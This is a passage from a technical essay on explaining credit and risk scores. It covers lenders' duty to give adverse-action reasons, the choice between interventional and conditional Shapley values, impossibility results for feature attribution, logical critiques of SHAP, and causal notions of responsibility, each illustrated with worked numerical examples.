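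The group just above the pass mark seems more useful to the applicant, who probably wants to know what separated them from those who passed. It still doesn't give them a counterfactual explanation, because they need 33 more points and matching that group's average on length of credit history would add only 15. The lender also doesn't have to say which way a factor counted, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". But under the commentary, the reasons must relate only to factors that the system actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason.

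Both methods assume that each factor has its own points. Many machine-learning models have no such points, so the lender needs an attribution method to produce them. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB told lenders that they may not use a complex algorithm if it leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In a note, it added that explanation methods applied after the fact only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation.

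CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the bureau withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, including a 2023 circular on the same notices. The withdrawal removed the bureau's guidance on complex algorithms, but the duty to give reasons remains because it comes from the act and the regulation.

The bureau then amended the regulation itself, effective July 21, 2026. According to the summary in CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the rule concerns disparate impact (neutral practices that disadvantage a protected group), the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programs. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, which is hostile to the rule, lists the notices to refused applicants among the provisions left unchanged. Plaintiffs in a pending lawsuit have asked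 a federal court to vacate the rule, but a win would only restore the old text on those three subjects.

So the duty to give specific reasons still applies, whatever kind of model the lender uses. The CFPB may have restated its 2022 position in a May 2026 circular, which Liput (2026) describes in a trade-press column, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*. A lender should confirm this with the bureau before relying on it.

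### Two ways to switch a factor off

When the baseline is a collection of records instead of a single case, the analyst keeps some factors at their current values, draws values for the rest from the records, and averages the resulting scores:

v(S) = average of f(current values of the factors in S, drawn values of the rest)

Here f is the model. Subtracting the average score over all the records from v(S) gives the change used in the Shapley formula earlier. The remaining question is which records to draw from.

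- Interventional removal draws from all the records, whatever the values of the factors in S. It is also known as marginal removal.
- Conditional removal draws only from records that match the current values of the factors in S.

If the factors are independent, this makes no difference. If they are correlated, it can make a large one.

Suppose the company's ticketing system opens a ticket for every alert, so the two counts are always equal. If we leave exposure out of the formula to keep the numbers small, the score is 30 + 10 × alerts. The formula doesn't use tickets. Half of the recorded weeks have 1 alert and 1 ticket, for a score of 40, and the other half have 3 of each, for a score of 60. The average is 50. This week has 3 of each, so its score is 10 points above the average, and the task is to divide those 10 points between alerts and tickets.

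With interventional removal, if the analyst keeps alerts at 3 and draws tickets from all the weeks, the score is always 60, because tickets don't affect the score. If the analyst keeps tickets at 3 and draws alerts, the score is 40 half the time and 60 half the time, which averages to 50. Alerts therefore contribute 10 and tickets 0. That matches the formula, but the analyst had to run it on weeks that never happen, with 3 alerts and 1 ticket or 1 alert and 3 tickets.

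Conditional removal avoids those weeks. When the analyst keeps tickets at 3, the only matching weeks also have 3 alerts, so the score is 60. Keeping alerts at 3 also gives 60. Either factor adds the full 10 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so each has a Shapley value of 5, even though the formula doesn't include tickets.

Nearly identical inputs give much the same result. If the two counts agree in 95% of weeks, equally often in busy and quiet weeks, tickets still get 4.5 points and alerts get 5.5.

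This technically satisfies the null-player axiom, under which a factor that never changes the score gets zero, because the axiom applies to v. Learning that there were 3 tickets changes the average score among matching weeks, so tickets aren't a null player in the conditional v, even though they never change the formula's output.

### "True to the model" and "true to the data"

Impossible combinations did no harm in that example because the formula was so simple. With a trained model they can be a serious problem. Training only rewards a model for its output on cases that occur, so its output on a loan of £200,000 with a monthly repayment of £50 may be close to arbitrary. These four formulas give the same score in every recorded week:

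| Formula | Interventional contributions (alerts, tickets) | Conditional contributions (alerts, tickets) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 + 10 × alerts | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |
| 30 + 10 × tickets | 0, 10 | 5, 5 |
| 30 + 5 × alerts + 5 × tickets | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| 30 + 50 × alerts − 40 × tickets | 50, −40 | 5, 5 |

The formulas give the same score in every recorded week, yet their interventional contributions range from −40 to 50, which can seem absurd. The conditional column can seem useless because it doesn't distinguish between the formulas. If the ticketing system breaks down in a week with 3 alerts and records 0 tickets, the formulas in the first two rows give 60 and 30, and the one in the last row gives 180. Someone responsible for the score would want to know about this difference, and only the interventional column gives any warning of it.

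Janzing and colleagues favour interventional removal because changing a value fed into an algorithm doesn't change the real feature behind it, so there is no reason to change the other inputs with it. They therefore see breaking the correlation as part of the method, not a defect. They also point out that the 2017 SHAP paper defined the contributions with conditional averages and treated independent draws as a convenient approximation to them. In their view, the contributions should be calculated with independent draws.

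Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, also object that conditional removal gives credit to inputs the model doesn't use. They describe a further problem with sparse data. Suppose an applicant is among the records and no two records share a value for any input, as can easily happen with incomes recorded to the penny. Keeping any single input fixed then leaves only the applicant's record, so each input on its own accounts for the entire difference from the average. All the inputs therefore get equal shares, regardless of how the model uses them. Analysts can avoid this by estimating the conditional averages with a second statistical model, but then the explanation also depends on that model being right.

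The two labels come from *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), which argues that the choice depends on the application. It illustrates interventional removal with credit, where an applicant wants to know which inputs to change to lower the predicted risk. Changing an input that the model ignores would not lower it. The example for conditional removal is a researcher who fits a model to gene-expression data to learn which genes carry information about the outcome. The model may use one of several correlated genes more or less by accident. Conditional removal spreads the contribution across all of them, so the researcher does not overlook the others.

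For a risk score, the case for interventional removal seems stronger. The first of the three claims separated at the start was about the calculation, but conditional contributions mix facts about the calculation with facts about the records. Conditional contributions don't support the claims about causes or harm either. Tickets get 5 points because they are correlated with alerts, but closing tickets would not reduce the number of alerts. Conditional removal could also lead a lender to name a factor its system never scored, which the commentary on Regulation B rules out.

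Impossible combinations are still a problem, but the analyst can reduce the damage by treating correlated inputs as a single factor and switching them together. As a group, alerts and tickets contribute 10 points in all four rows of the table, under either kind of removal. But the group's contribution no longer shows which of the two inputs the model uses.

### An experiment by Bank of England staff

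*Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog by Cickovic and Serafino of the Bank's model review division, describes an experiment on how much correlation matters in practice. The researchers generated two artificial datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other. Most of the correlations were weak (the median absolute correlation was about 0.20), but a smaller number of pairs had stronger ones. In both datasets, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise, so the researchers knew the true weights.

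They trained four kinds of model on each dataset: linear regression, a random forest, gradient boosting (which, like a random forest, combines many decision trees) and a neural network. They then ranked the features by importance with four methods:

- SHAP.
- LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs near one case.
- Partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one feature varies.
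- Permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the rows and measures how much accuracy the model loses.

Finally, they used Spearman's rank correlation to compare each ranking with the ranking by true weights. The correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They repeated the exercise 500 times and reported the agreement for the top 10 features.

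With independent features, all the methods recovered the true ranking almost perfectly, and the results barely varied between runs. With correlated features, the median agreement with the true ranking typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8. The results also varied far more, and in some runs the agreement was negative. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the ranking or out of the top 10, while features with little or no true weight often moved up. An analyst normally has one dataset, not 500, and so can't tell whether the ranking it produces is accurate.

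Cickovic and Serafino's experiment compares the explanations with the weights that generated the data, but a trained model may not use those weights. Low agreement could mean that the explanation misdescribes the model, or that it is accurate and the model relies on different features from the ones that produced the outcome. The experiment therefore doesn't quite support their conclusion that the methods become unreliable under realistic conditions, "making it harder to identify which features are genuinely driving a model's behaviour".

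The tickets example shows how much an accurate description of a formula can differ from the true weights. Suppose that alerts alone determine the true risk, but training produces the formula 30 + 10 × tickets, and its predictions are perfect. Interventional SHAP gives tickets 10 points and alerts 0, which describes the formula perfectly but reverses the true ranking of the two factors. Random forests are prone to a milder version of this error, because a tree can split on one feature in place of another that is correlated with it.

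Linear regression would be a good way to separate the two possibilities because its fitted weights can be read directly, and correlation shouldn't stop the methods from recovering them. A feature's interventional SHAP contribution is its fitted weight times the difference between its value and its average, and the slope of its partial dependence plot is the fitted weight. The accuracy lost by shuffling the feature depends on its fitted weight and on how widely it varies. If agreement falls for linear regression, the cause must be something else, such as errors in the fitted weights, differences in how widely the features vary, or software settings. With 50,000 rows, errors in the fitted weights should usually be small, so a large fall would need further explanation.

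The experiment is good evidence against the common practice of training a model, looking at the attribution, and concluding that the top features drive defaults. That conclusion is about the world, and correlated features undermine it even in an easy case where the true relationship is a plain sum. The experiment is much weaker evidence that the methods misdescribe fitted models. The impossible combinations give a reason to expect some such errors too, but measuring them would require comparing the explanations with the fitted model, or replacing the trained model with a formula whose weights the researchers chose.

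Calling the correlations "mild" could be misleading. The median was about 0.20, but the few strongly correlated pairs may have caused most of the damage, and the reported results don't separate their effect from that of the other pairs.

Cickovic and Serafino recommend grouping correlated features and reporting contributions for the groups, though they note that defining the groups can itself become a research task when there are many features. They regard conditional SHAP, and a version of SHAP based on a causal diagram, as too resource-intensive and fragile for routine use. They also suggest exploring how the output changes under structured "what if" variations in the inputs. This has the same problem unless the analyst changes correlated inputs together. For example, raising the loan amount without changing the repayment creates another impossible combination.

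### Does the choice matter to the people who read the explanation?

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, April 2026) compares eight versions of the Shapley value that differ only in how they treat a switched-off factor. The researchers, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, showed the variants to people who review risky cases. Two versions use a fixed baseline, of either zeros or averages, and a third draws values uniformly from a range. Marginal removal is the interventional kind described above. Joint-marginal removal also breaks the correlations among the switched-off factors, because it draws each one separately. The remaining three are conditional removal and two versions whose comparison cases depend on the model's output.

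The study covered two kinds of model and five datasets, including one of real financial transactions. Thirty-seven participants, some professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. In each review they saw the model's score, usually with an explanation, decided whether the case was risky, and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. The researchers assigned the variants at random, kept the screen layout the same, and included cases without an explanation for comparison.

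No variant reliably improved the accuracy of the decisions, but some raised confidence. Compared with no explanation, the odds of a higher confidence rating were 1.58 times as high with conditional removal, 1.55 times with one of the output-dependent versions, and 1.49 times with the baseline of averages. With marginal removal they were 1.11 times as high, which is within the margin of error of no effect. Conditional removal, which can credit inputs that the model doesn't use, raised confidence the most without reliably improving accuracy. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias here, meaning that people rely on a system more than its quality justifies.

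For conditional removal, the estimated odds ratio for accuracy was 0.99 with a standard error of 0.19, so the data are compatible with a moderate improvement or a moderate decline. According to the study's summary, explanations "consistently" raised confidence, but this finding is stronger for some variants than for explanations in general.

The clarity ratings differed again, with participants rating joint-marginal explanations clearest even though that variant ignores correlations the most. They found the zero baseline, the uniform draws and one of the output-dependent versions confusing. Yet the zero baseline had done best on one standard automated test of faithfulness, which removes the top-ranked features and measures how quickly the model's predictions become uncertain. None of the study's automated measures predicted higher clarity or confidence. Confidence was lower with explanations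 that concentrated the credit on a few features, contrary to the usual assumption that short explanations are easier to use.

To make the variants equally fast, the researchers trained networks to predict the contributions instead of calculating them for each case, which complicates the comparison. They checked the predictions against a slower and more accurate calculation and judged the match good enough to attribute the differences between variants to their definitions. This is convincing for the zero baseline, where the network picked the correct top feature in about 90% of cases, and fairly convincing for marginal removal, where it did so in 80%. For conditional removal the figure was only 63%, so some of that variant's differences from the others may be estimation error.

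Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recommend marginal, joint-marginal and conditional removal for clarity, but warn that conditional removal can inflate confidence. This warning is another reason for an analyst choosing between the last two kinds in the tickets example to prefer the interventional one.

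## Proven limits of Shapley-based attribution

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when correlated inputs nearly duplicate each other, as alerts and tickets did, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Two other proven limits apply even if the inputs are independent and the analyst calculates every contribution exactly. One applies to using a contribution to predict what happens when a factor changes, and the other to using it to judge whether a factor mattered to the result.

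### A positive contribution with a negative effect

Suppose the company also scores each employee's account for the risk that someone tricks its owner into revealing the password. The score depends only on the owner's months of service. It starts at 0, rises by 10 points a month for six months as the account gets access to more systems, and then falls by 5 points a month as the owner gains experience. After eight months, the score is 60 − 10 = 50.

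With a single factor there is nothing to divide, so every complete method gives it the whole difference from the baseline:

| Baseline | Baseline score | Contribution of months of service | Effect of one more month |
|---|---|---|---|
| New employee | 0 | +50 | −5 |
| Five months | 50 | 0 | −5 |
| Six months | 60 | −10 | −5 |

One more month of service would lower the score in both rows, even though length of service contributes 50 points in the first and nothing in the second.

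A different formula might stay at 0 for three months and then rise by 10 points a month. It would also give 50 after eight months, so the contribution compared with a new employee would again be +50, but one more month would add 10 points. Someone who sees only the +50 can't tell which formula the company uses, or whether the score is about to rise or fall.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their theorem has four conditions:

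- The method is complete, so the contributions add up to the model's output for the case minus its average output over the baseline.
- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of one-variable functions, each factor gets the contribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions with any behaviour of interest near the case and straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.
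- The baseline includes some values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about. If the baseline is the training data, a single record outside the range can be enough.

The user must use a factor's contribution to choose between two descriptions of how the output responds when that factor moves within the range. For example, the output might rise or fall, or it might change or stay flat. The user may apply any decision rule.

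The theorem implies that, for any rule a user follows to decide whether a model is rising or falling, the chance of being right on the worst-case rising model and the chance of being right on the worst-case falling model add up to at most 100%. Flipping a coin gives 50% + 50%, and always answering "rising" gives 100% + 0%, so the user can get the same guarantee without looking at the contribution.

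In the months-of-service example, suppose the user asks how the score responds to changes of up to one month either way, from seven to nine months. The contribution is the score at eight months minus the average score over the baseline. Changing the formula outside that range can change the baseline average without changing the scores between seven and nine months. The contribution can therefore take any value while the behaviour in the range stays the same, so for every contribution there is a model that rises over the range and another that falls.

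Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study that drew the kind of conclusion the theorem rules out. The study, which examined eligibility criteria for cancer trials, took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. The second row of the table shows how that inference can be wrong.

A guarantee that fails for the worst model in a rich class may still hold for the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues address this possibility in two ways. First, they consider a simple family of one-variable models, a·xⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the case is x = 1. They conclude that the sign of the contribution disagrees with the direction of the model for between 25% and 50% of these models. For instance, if n = 2 and a = 1, the output is rising at x = 1. But if the baseline values average 0 and their squares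 average 0.75, the contribution is 0 − 0.75 = −0.75.

As stated, the result restricts only the average of xⁿ over the baseline, but it also seems to require that the baseline values themselves average about zero or less. For example, if n = 2 and every baseline value is 0.8, the sign would be wrong for only about 2% of the models.

Their second response is an experiment with ten neural networks trained on each of eight standard datasets, five of them tables (including one of credit approvals) and three of them images. For a random sample of test cases, they moved one factor at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. They then tried to predict from the contributions whether raising the factor raises the output, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to the factor, meaning that it varies more than it does for 80% of other factors. SHAP and integrated gradients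 were close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, such as its slope, sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

The experiment is less damaging to SHAP than it looks. The researchers predicted the direction of a factor's effect by checking whether its contribution exceeded a threshold, but ignored whether the factor was above or below its baseline. That rule fails even for a plain sum. If the company's weekly score has a baseline of 3 alerts and this week has 1, alerts contribute −20, although one more alert would add 10. A sensible user would divide −20 by the difference of −2 alerts and get the correct weight of 10. Integrated gradients generally did better when the baseline was each factor's minimum than when it was the average. Since no factor can be below its minimum, this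 suggests that the rule caused some of the failures. The theorem isn't affected, because it covers every possible rule.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then running the model to answer that question. To learn how one more month of service changes the score, the company can calculate the score at nine months, which is 45. For very small changes, the slope at the current value is enough, and it doesn't depend on a baseline.

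Questions about a range of changes need more runs, but not necessarily many. Suppose the output never changes by more than the input does, and the user wants to know whether raising a factor by up to 5% can move the output by 1% or has no effect. Runs at increases of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% are enough to tell, because if the output moves by 1% anywhere in that range, it will still differ from its original value at the nearest tested increase.

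The number of runs needed grows exponentially when several factors can change together. For ten factors, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect this kind of sensitivity over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. That is practical for a fast model but not for a test that takes an hour.

The +50 is still correct: the account does score 50 points more than a new employee's, and contributions are a valid way to divide such a difference among several factors. They also predict the effects of changes if the user knows that the model is a plain sum and that the factor isn't at its baseline value. A user who doesn't know the model's shape can't infer the effect of a change from the contributions.

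### Irrelevant factors with large contributions

Huang and Marques-Silva raise a different objection to SHAP in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), where they compare exact Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. A set of factors is sufficient if keeping them at their current values guarantees the same output, whatever values the others take. For numerical outputs, "the same" means within a chosen tolerance. A factor is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would become insufficient if any factor were removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

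For some functions, an irrelevant factor gets a larger Shapley value than a relevant one, and for others, a relevant factor gets a value of zero. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree in which an irrelevant factor has the largest absolute Shapley value.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, give an example with only two factors. Here it is with the numbers rescaled and a story added. The company scores its computers as follows:

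| Centrally managed | Online | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 60 |
| Yes | No | 60 |
| No | Yes | 80 |
| No | No | 0 |

All four kinds are equally common, so the average score is 50. The computer whose score we want to explain is managed and online, and its score of 60 is 10 points above the average. A managed computer scores 60 whether or not it is online, so management is relevant to this score and the internet connection is irrelevant.

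Each factor's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two possible orders. If management comes first, the average goes from 50 to 60, and the connection then adds nothing. If the connection comes first, the average goes from 50 to 70 (the average for online computers), and management then lowers it to 60. Management's contributions of +10 and −10 average to 0, while the connection's contributions of 0 and +20 average to 10, so the irrelevant factor receives all 10 points. Interventional and conditional removal give the same result here because the two factors are independent.

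The conference talk *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) compares two decision trees to show where such results come from. Both trees output 1 whenever the first factor is 1. They differ only in two outputs for cases where the first factor is 0, which are 4 and 7 in the first tree and 2 and 3 in the second. For the same case, where the first factor is 1, the contributions of the three factors are 0, 0.08 and −0.50 in the first tree and 0.28, 0.03 and −0.22 in the second. Only the first factor is relevant in either tree, but its contribution goes from the smallest in absolute size to the largest because of outputs for cases unlike the one being explained. The impossibility theorem relies on the same dependence on distant cases.

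### How common the mismatches are

The talk also gives counts for all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no inputs. Each function has 16 cases to explain.

| Mismatch | Share of functions with at least one | Mismatches per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant factor has a non-zero Shapley value | 99.67% | 74.5 |
| An irrelevant factor has a larger value than a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0 |
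| A relevant factor has a value of zero | 11.90% | 4.1 |
| An irrelevant factor has the largest value of all | 1.90% | 0.16 |

The sizes in the table ignore signs, and the first row is less worrying than it looks. For example, if an alarm sounds whenever there is smoke or heat, and there is smoke but no heat, then heat is irrelevant because smoke alone is sufficient. If all four combinations of smoke and heat are equally likely, smoke gets a Shapley value of +3/8 and heat gets −1/8. Heat's value is negative because the alarm is less likely to sound when there is no heat, so it is hard to call that value a mistake.

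The second row is more serious, but it covers at most one case in ten. The counts show that mismatches are easy to construct, but not how often they occur in practice, because most of these functions look nothing like a trained risk model.

Létoffé and colleagues show that the problem extends beyond tables and trees, whose output jumps from one value to another. With two factors, the Shapley values depend only on four averages, which are 50, 60, 70 and 60 in the computer example, so any other function with the same averages gets the same contributions. They therefore looked for functions of two continuous inputs that reproduce this pattern and whose output stays the same as long as the first input doesn't change.

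Their first such function has jumps, and their second is continuous, with a limit on how steeply it can change (the "Lipschitz" condition in the paper's title). They then argue that one can smooth the remaining corners by replacing the function in narrow strips with polynomials that match it at the edges and preserve the averages, so smoothness alone doesn't make a model safe. They describe this step without writing out the resulting function.

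### Two meanings of "no influence"

Marques-Silva accepts that the theory of Shapley values is correct and attributes the problem to the quantity SHAP applies it to, the v(S) of the earlier sections. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) note in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* that each choice of v has its own Shapley values. One could therefore defend SHAP on the grounds that its v measures how the average output changes as one learns more about a case.

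The result for the computer is right by that measure. Someone who knows nothing about a computer expects a score of 50. Learning that it is online raises the expected score by 20 if they don't know whether it is managed and by nothing if they know that it is, for an average of 10.

The disagreement is about what "no influence" means. Under the null-player axiom, a factor has no influence if it never changes any computer's score. The internet connection changes the score of unmanaged computers, so the axiom doesn't require its contribution to be zero. The connection has no influence under the logical definition because it can't change this computer's score while the computer remains managed. Both definitions are reasonable, and a mismatch between them doesn't mean that either calculation is wrong.

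This defence seems right as far as it goes, but it doesn't support the common assumption that removing a factor will lower the score by that factor's contribution. An administrator who sees "connection +10, management 0" may take the computer offline, but the score will still be 60. The weekly score had a similar mismatch, since removing exposure's 10 points would not always have avoided a review.

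SHAP can therefore still explain how a case differs from the average and divide the difference, in points, among the factors. It can't establish which factors determined the result for this case, or which ones someone could change without affecting it. Printing the two deltas next to each Shapley value, as suggested earlier, would help. Management has a Shapley value of 0 but deltas of +10 and −10, which show that it matters. The connection has a Shapley value of 10 and deltas of +20 and 0, and the 0 shows that disconnecting this computer would not change its score.

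### The proposed correction

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé keep the Shapley formula but redefine v(S) as 1 if the factors in S are sufficient for the output and 0 if they aren't. For the managed, online computer, management alone is sufficient and the connection alone isn't, so management gets 1 and the connection gets 0. An irrelevant factor always gets 0, because adding it never makes an insufficient set sufficient.

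Checking sufficiency exactly is unrealistic for very complex models. *The Explanation Game -- Rekindled (Extended Version)* (2025) presents nuSHAP, a tool that uses a sample of records instead. It treats a set of factors as sufficient if every sampled record that matches the case on those factors has the same output. It then estimates the Shapley values by sampling.

The researchers compared the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets, using a measure that is 1 when both methods put the same top features in the same order and 0 when they share no top features. Agreement averaged 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers, 0.37 on census records and 0.00 on images of handwritten digits. nuSHAP was faster on six of the datasets, including the images (49 seconds against 281 for SHAP), and SHAP was faster on the other five. Marques-Silva presented the same figures in July 2026 and said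 nuSHAP was still a prototype.

He takes the low agreement as evidence that SHAP's results are very poor. But the comparison has no independent standard of quality, so it mainly shows that the two tools measure different things. Some of the disagreement may also come from SHAP's approximations. A more informative test would be to give people a task, such as finding a change that alters the output, and measure which ranking helps more.

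Any guarantee that nuSHAP will not mislead is relative to the sample, although *The Explanation Game -- Rekindled (Extended Version)* describes it as "guaranteed" not to. If no two records share a value for any input, each input is sufficient by itself, and all the inputs get equal scores. Conditional removal has the same problem with sparse data. Marques-Silva notes that the sufficiency check can use conditions other than exact equality, such as ranges, but someone then has to choose them.

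The corrected values have a more basic limitation for risk scores, because they always add up to 1 and so don't divide the points. In the company's weekly score, 30 + 10 × alerts + 5 × exposure, changing either input changes the output. With zero tolerance, only the two factors together are sufficient to determine the score, so each gets 1/2. Each would still get 1/2 if the weights were 1,000 and 1. A larger tolerance could give the factors different values, but those values would depend on the tolerance and on how far each input can vary. The original attribution of 20 points to alerts and 10 to exposure is more useful to someone who wants to know where those 30 points came from.

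## Why a contribution to the score need not be a cause of the harm

It is reasonable to read a contribution as a cause of the score. An analyst can change one input to the scoring formula, leave the others alone and run it again, which amounts to an experiment with no noise or hidden influences. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018) likewise treats equations as processes that give variables their values. The delta, or change in the score, is therefore a real causal effect of changing the input, and an unusually secure one.

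But the effect is on the score, and the harm has a mechanism of its own. Take a made-up factory that scores its weekly risk of injuries. A is 1 if the factory is understaffed and 0 if it isn't. B is the number of near-miss reports, which workers file when an accident almost happened. The equations are

B = 4A

score = 2A + 3B

harm = 5A

When the factory becomes understaffed, A goes from 0 to 1 and B from 0 to 4. The score rises by 14, and rerunning the formula credits 2 points to understaffing and 12 to the reports. Here is what happens if management then acts on one factor or the other:

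| Action | A | B | Score | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Restore the staff | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suppress the reports | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Restoring the staff lowers the score by 14 and the harm by 5, while suppressing the reports lowers the score by 12 but does not reduce the harm. A manager who targets the largest contribution will pick the action that prevents no injuries. In a real factory, suppressing the reports would probably increase the harm, because near-miss reports help people find hazards.

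Better accuracy can't fix this problem, because the score already predicts the harm perfectly as long as nobody interferes with the reports.

### Direct effects, total effects and proxies

The direct effect of understaffing on the score is 2 points, the change when A goes from 0 to 1 and the reports stay the same. The total effect is 14 points, the change when everything that depends on A also responds. The other 12 points are an indirect effect through the reports. Rerunning the formula one input at a time measures direct effects, because the analyst holds the other inputs fixed.

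The direct effects of the two factors are 2 and 12, which add up to the whole increase of 14. Their total effects are 14 and 12, which add up to 26, because the path from staffing through the reports to the score counts towards both. Replacing direct effects with total effects therefore doesn't give contributions that add up to the increase, although Shapley values on a causal graph can take such paths into account.

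The only cause of the harm can even have a direct effect of zero on the score. If the formula were 3.5 × B, every recorded week would keep the same score, but understaffing would contribute nothing. *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) allows for such cases by measuring the influence of any recorded attribute on a decision, whether or not the algorithm takes that attribute as an input.

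The reports are a proxy because they track a cause of the harm without causing it. A score can reasonably include a proxy, which is often the only thing anyone can measure in time. The proxy works as long as it still tracks the cause, but pressuring people to lower the number can easily break that link.

In the factory's records, weeks with more reports also have more harm, even though neither affects the other. Understaffing is a confounder, meaning that it causes both. To see how an analyst could detect this, suppose the link between staffing and reports is weaker, so that 80 out of 100 understaffed weeks have many reports and 20 out of 100 fully staffed weeks do. The harm is still 5 in every understaffed week and 0 in every fully staffed week.

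The average harm is then 4 in weeks with many reports and 1 in weeks with few, so it looks as though many reports add 3. But among understaffed weeks the harm is 5 with many reports and 5 with few, and among fully staffed weeks it is 0 either way. The general formula, which Galhotra and colleagues use in a version for probabilities, is

average harm if reports were set to r = sum over staffing levels s of (average harm in weeks with r and s) × (share of weeks with s)

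This gives 5 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 2.5 whether there are many reports or few, so setting the number of reports has no effect.

The calculation requires a record of staffing, a correct assumption that there are no other common causes, and weeks with both many and few reports at each staffing level. The original factory lacks this variation, because an understaffed week always has exactly 4 reports. No amount of data from that factory could show whether the reports or the staffing cause the injuries. That would take an intervention or prior knowledge of the causes.

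### When either of two causes is enough

A factor can also matter even though its delta is small. Suppose an industrial alarm sounds if either of two faults is present, and both are. Repairing either fault alone leaves the alarm sounding, so each has a delta of zero from the current state. An engineer who tests one repair at a time might wrongly conclude that neither fault has anything to do with the alarm.

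Epidemiologists have the same problem when they study whole populations. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, point out that some people acquire two complete sets of causes for a disease and would have become ill with either one. Studies then underestimate how many cases an exposure was involved in, and a true cause can appear not to be one. Redundant parts of a neural network can similarly hide each other's effects.

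Chockler and Halpern answer this with a definition by Halpern and Judea Pearl, which tests a factor under a contingency, a set of changes to other factors. Roughly, a factor is an actual cause of an outcome if some contingency leaves the outcome unchanged but makes it depend on the factor. If the second fault is repaired, the alarm still sounds, but repairing the first as well would stop it. So the first fault is an actual cause, and by the same argument so is the second.

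Chockler and Halpern define a factor's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the factor decisive. Each fault needs one such change, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. They also give the example of an election won 11–0. Five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each of the six voters in the majority has a responsibility of 1.

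Responsibility can look like a Shapley value, but it measures something else. In this table, the baseline for the Shapley values has no faults and no votes for the winner:

| Situation | Effect of changing one factor | Responsibility of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two faults, either is enough | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two faults, both are needed | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 6–5 vote, for the winner's voters | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |
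| 11–0 vote | 0 | 1/6 | 1/11 |

The Shapley values always add up to 1. The responsibilities add up to 1, 2, 6 and 11/6, because responsibility measures how close each factor is to being decisive and doesn't divide a total among the factors. The Shapley values are the same in the first two rows, although stopping the alarm takes two repairs in the first case and one in the second.

The rule that a contingency must not change the outcome by itself excludes irrelevant factors. *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence* (Bertossi, 2023) gives the example of a faulty circuit in which an AND gate feeds an OR gate. A fault in the OR gate is enough to explain the wrong output, but a fault in the AND gate would explain it only alongside a fault in the OR gate. The OR gate therefore has a responsibility of 1 and the AND gate has 0.

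These verdicts also depend on how much detail the causal model includes. Chockler and Halpern describe Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. A model that records only who threw and whether the bottle broke has the same structure as the alarm example, so both children count as causes. A better model also records whose rock hit the bottle. In that model, Billy is a cause only if the bottle would break when he throws and Suzy doesn't, even with other facts about his throw held at their actual values. One of those facts is that his rock didn't hit the bottle, so the bottle survives. Suzy's responsibility is therefore 1/2 and Billy's is 0. Likewise, a log that records only which faults were present isn't enough to determine which of them tripped the alarm.

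None of this determines who deserves blame. Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility they should expect to have, given what they know. If one marksman in a firing squad of ten has live bullets and nobody in the squad knows which one, that marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that this definition leaves out people's intentions and the alternatives they had.

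### The COUNTER and RESP scores

Bertossi, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes*, adapt these ideas to a model that outputs 1 for a bad result, such as refusing a loan, and 0 for a good one. They start with a score called COUNTER:

COUNTER = current output − average output when the factor varies and the other inputs stay the same

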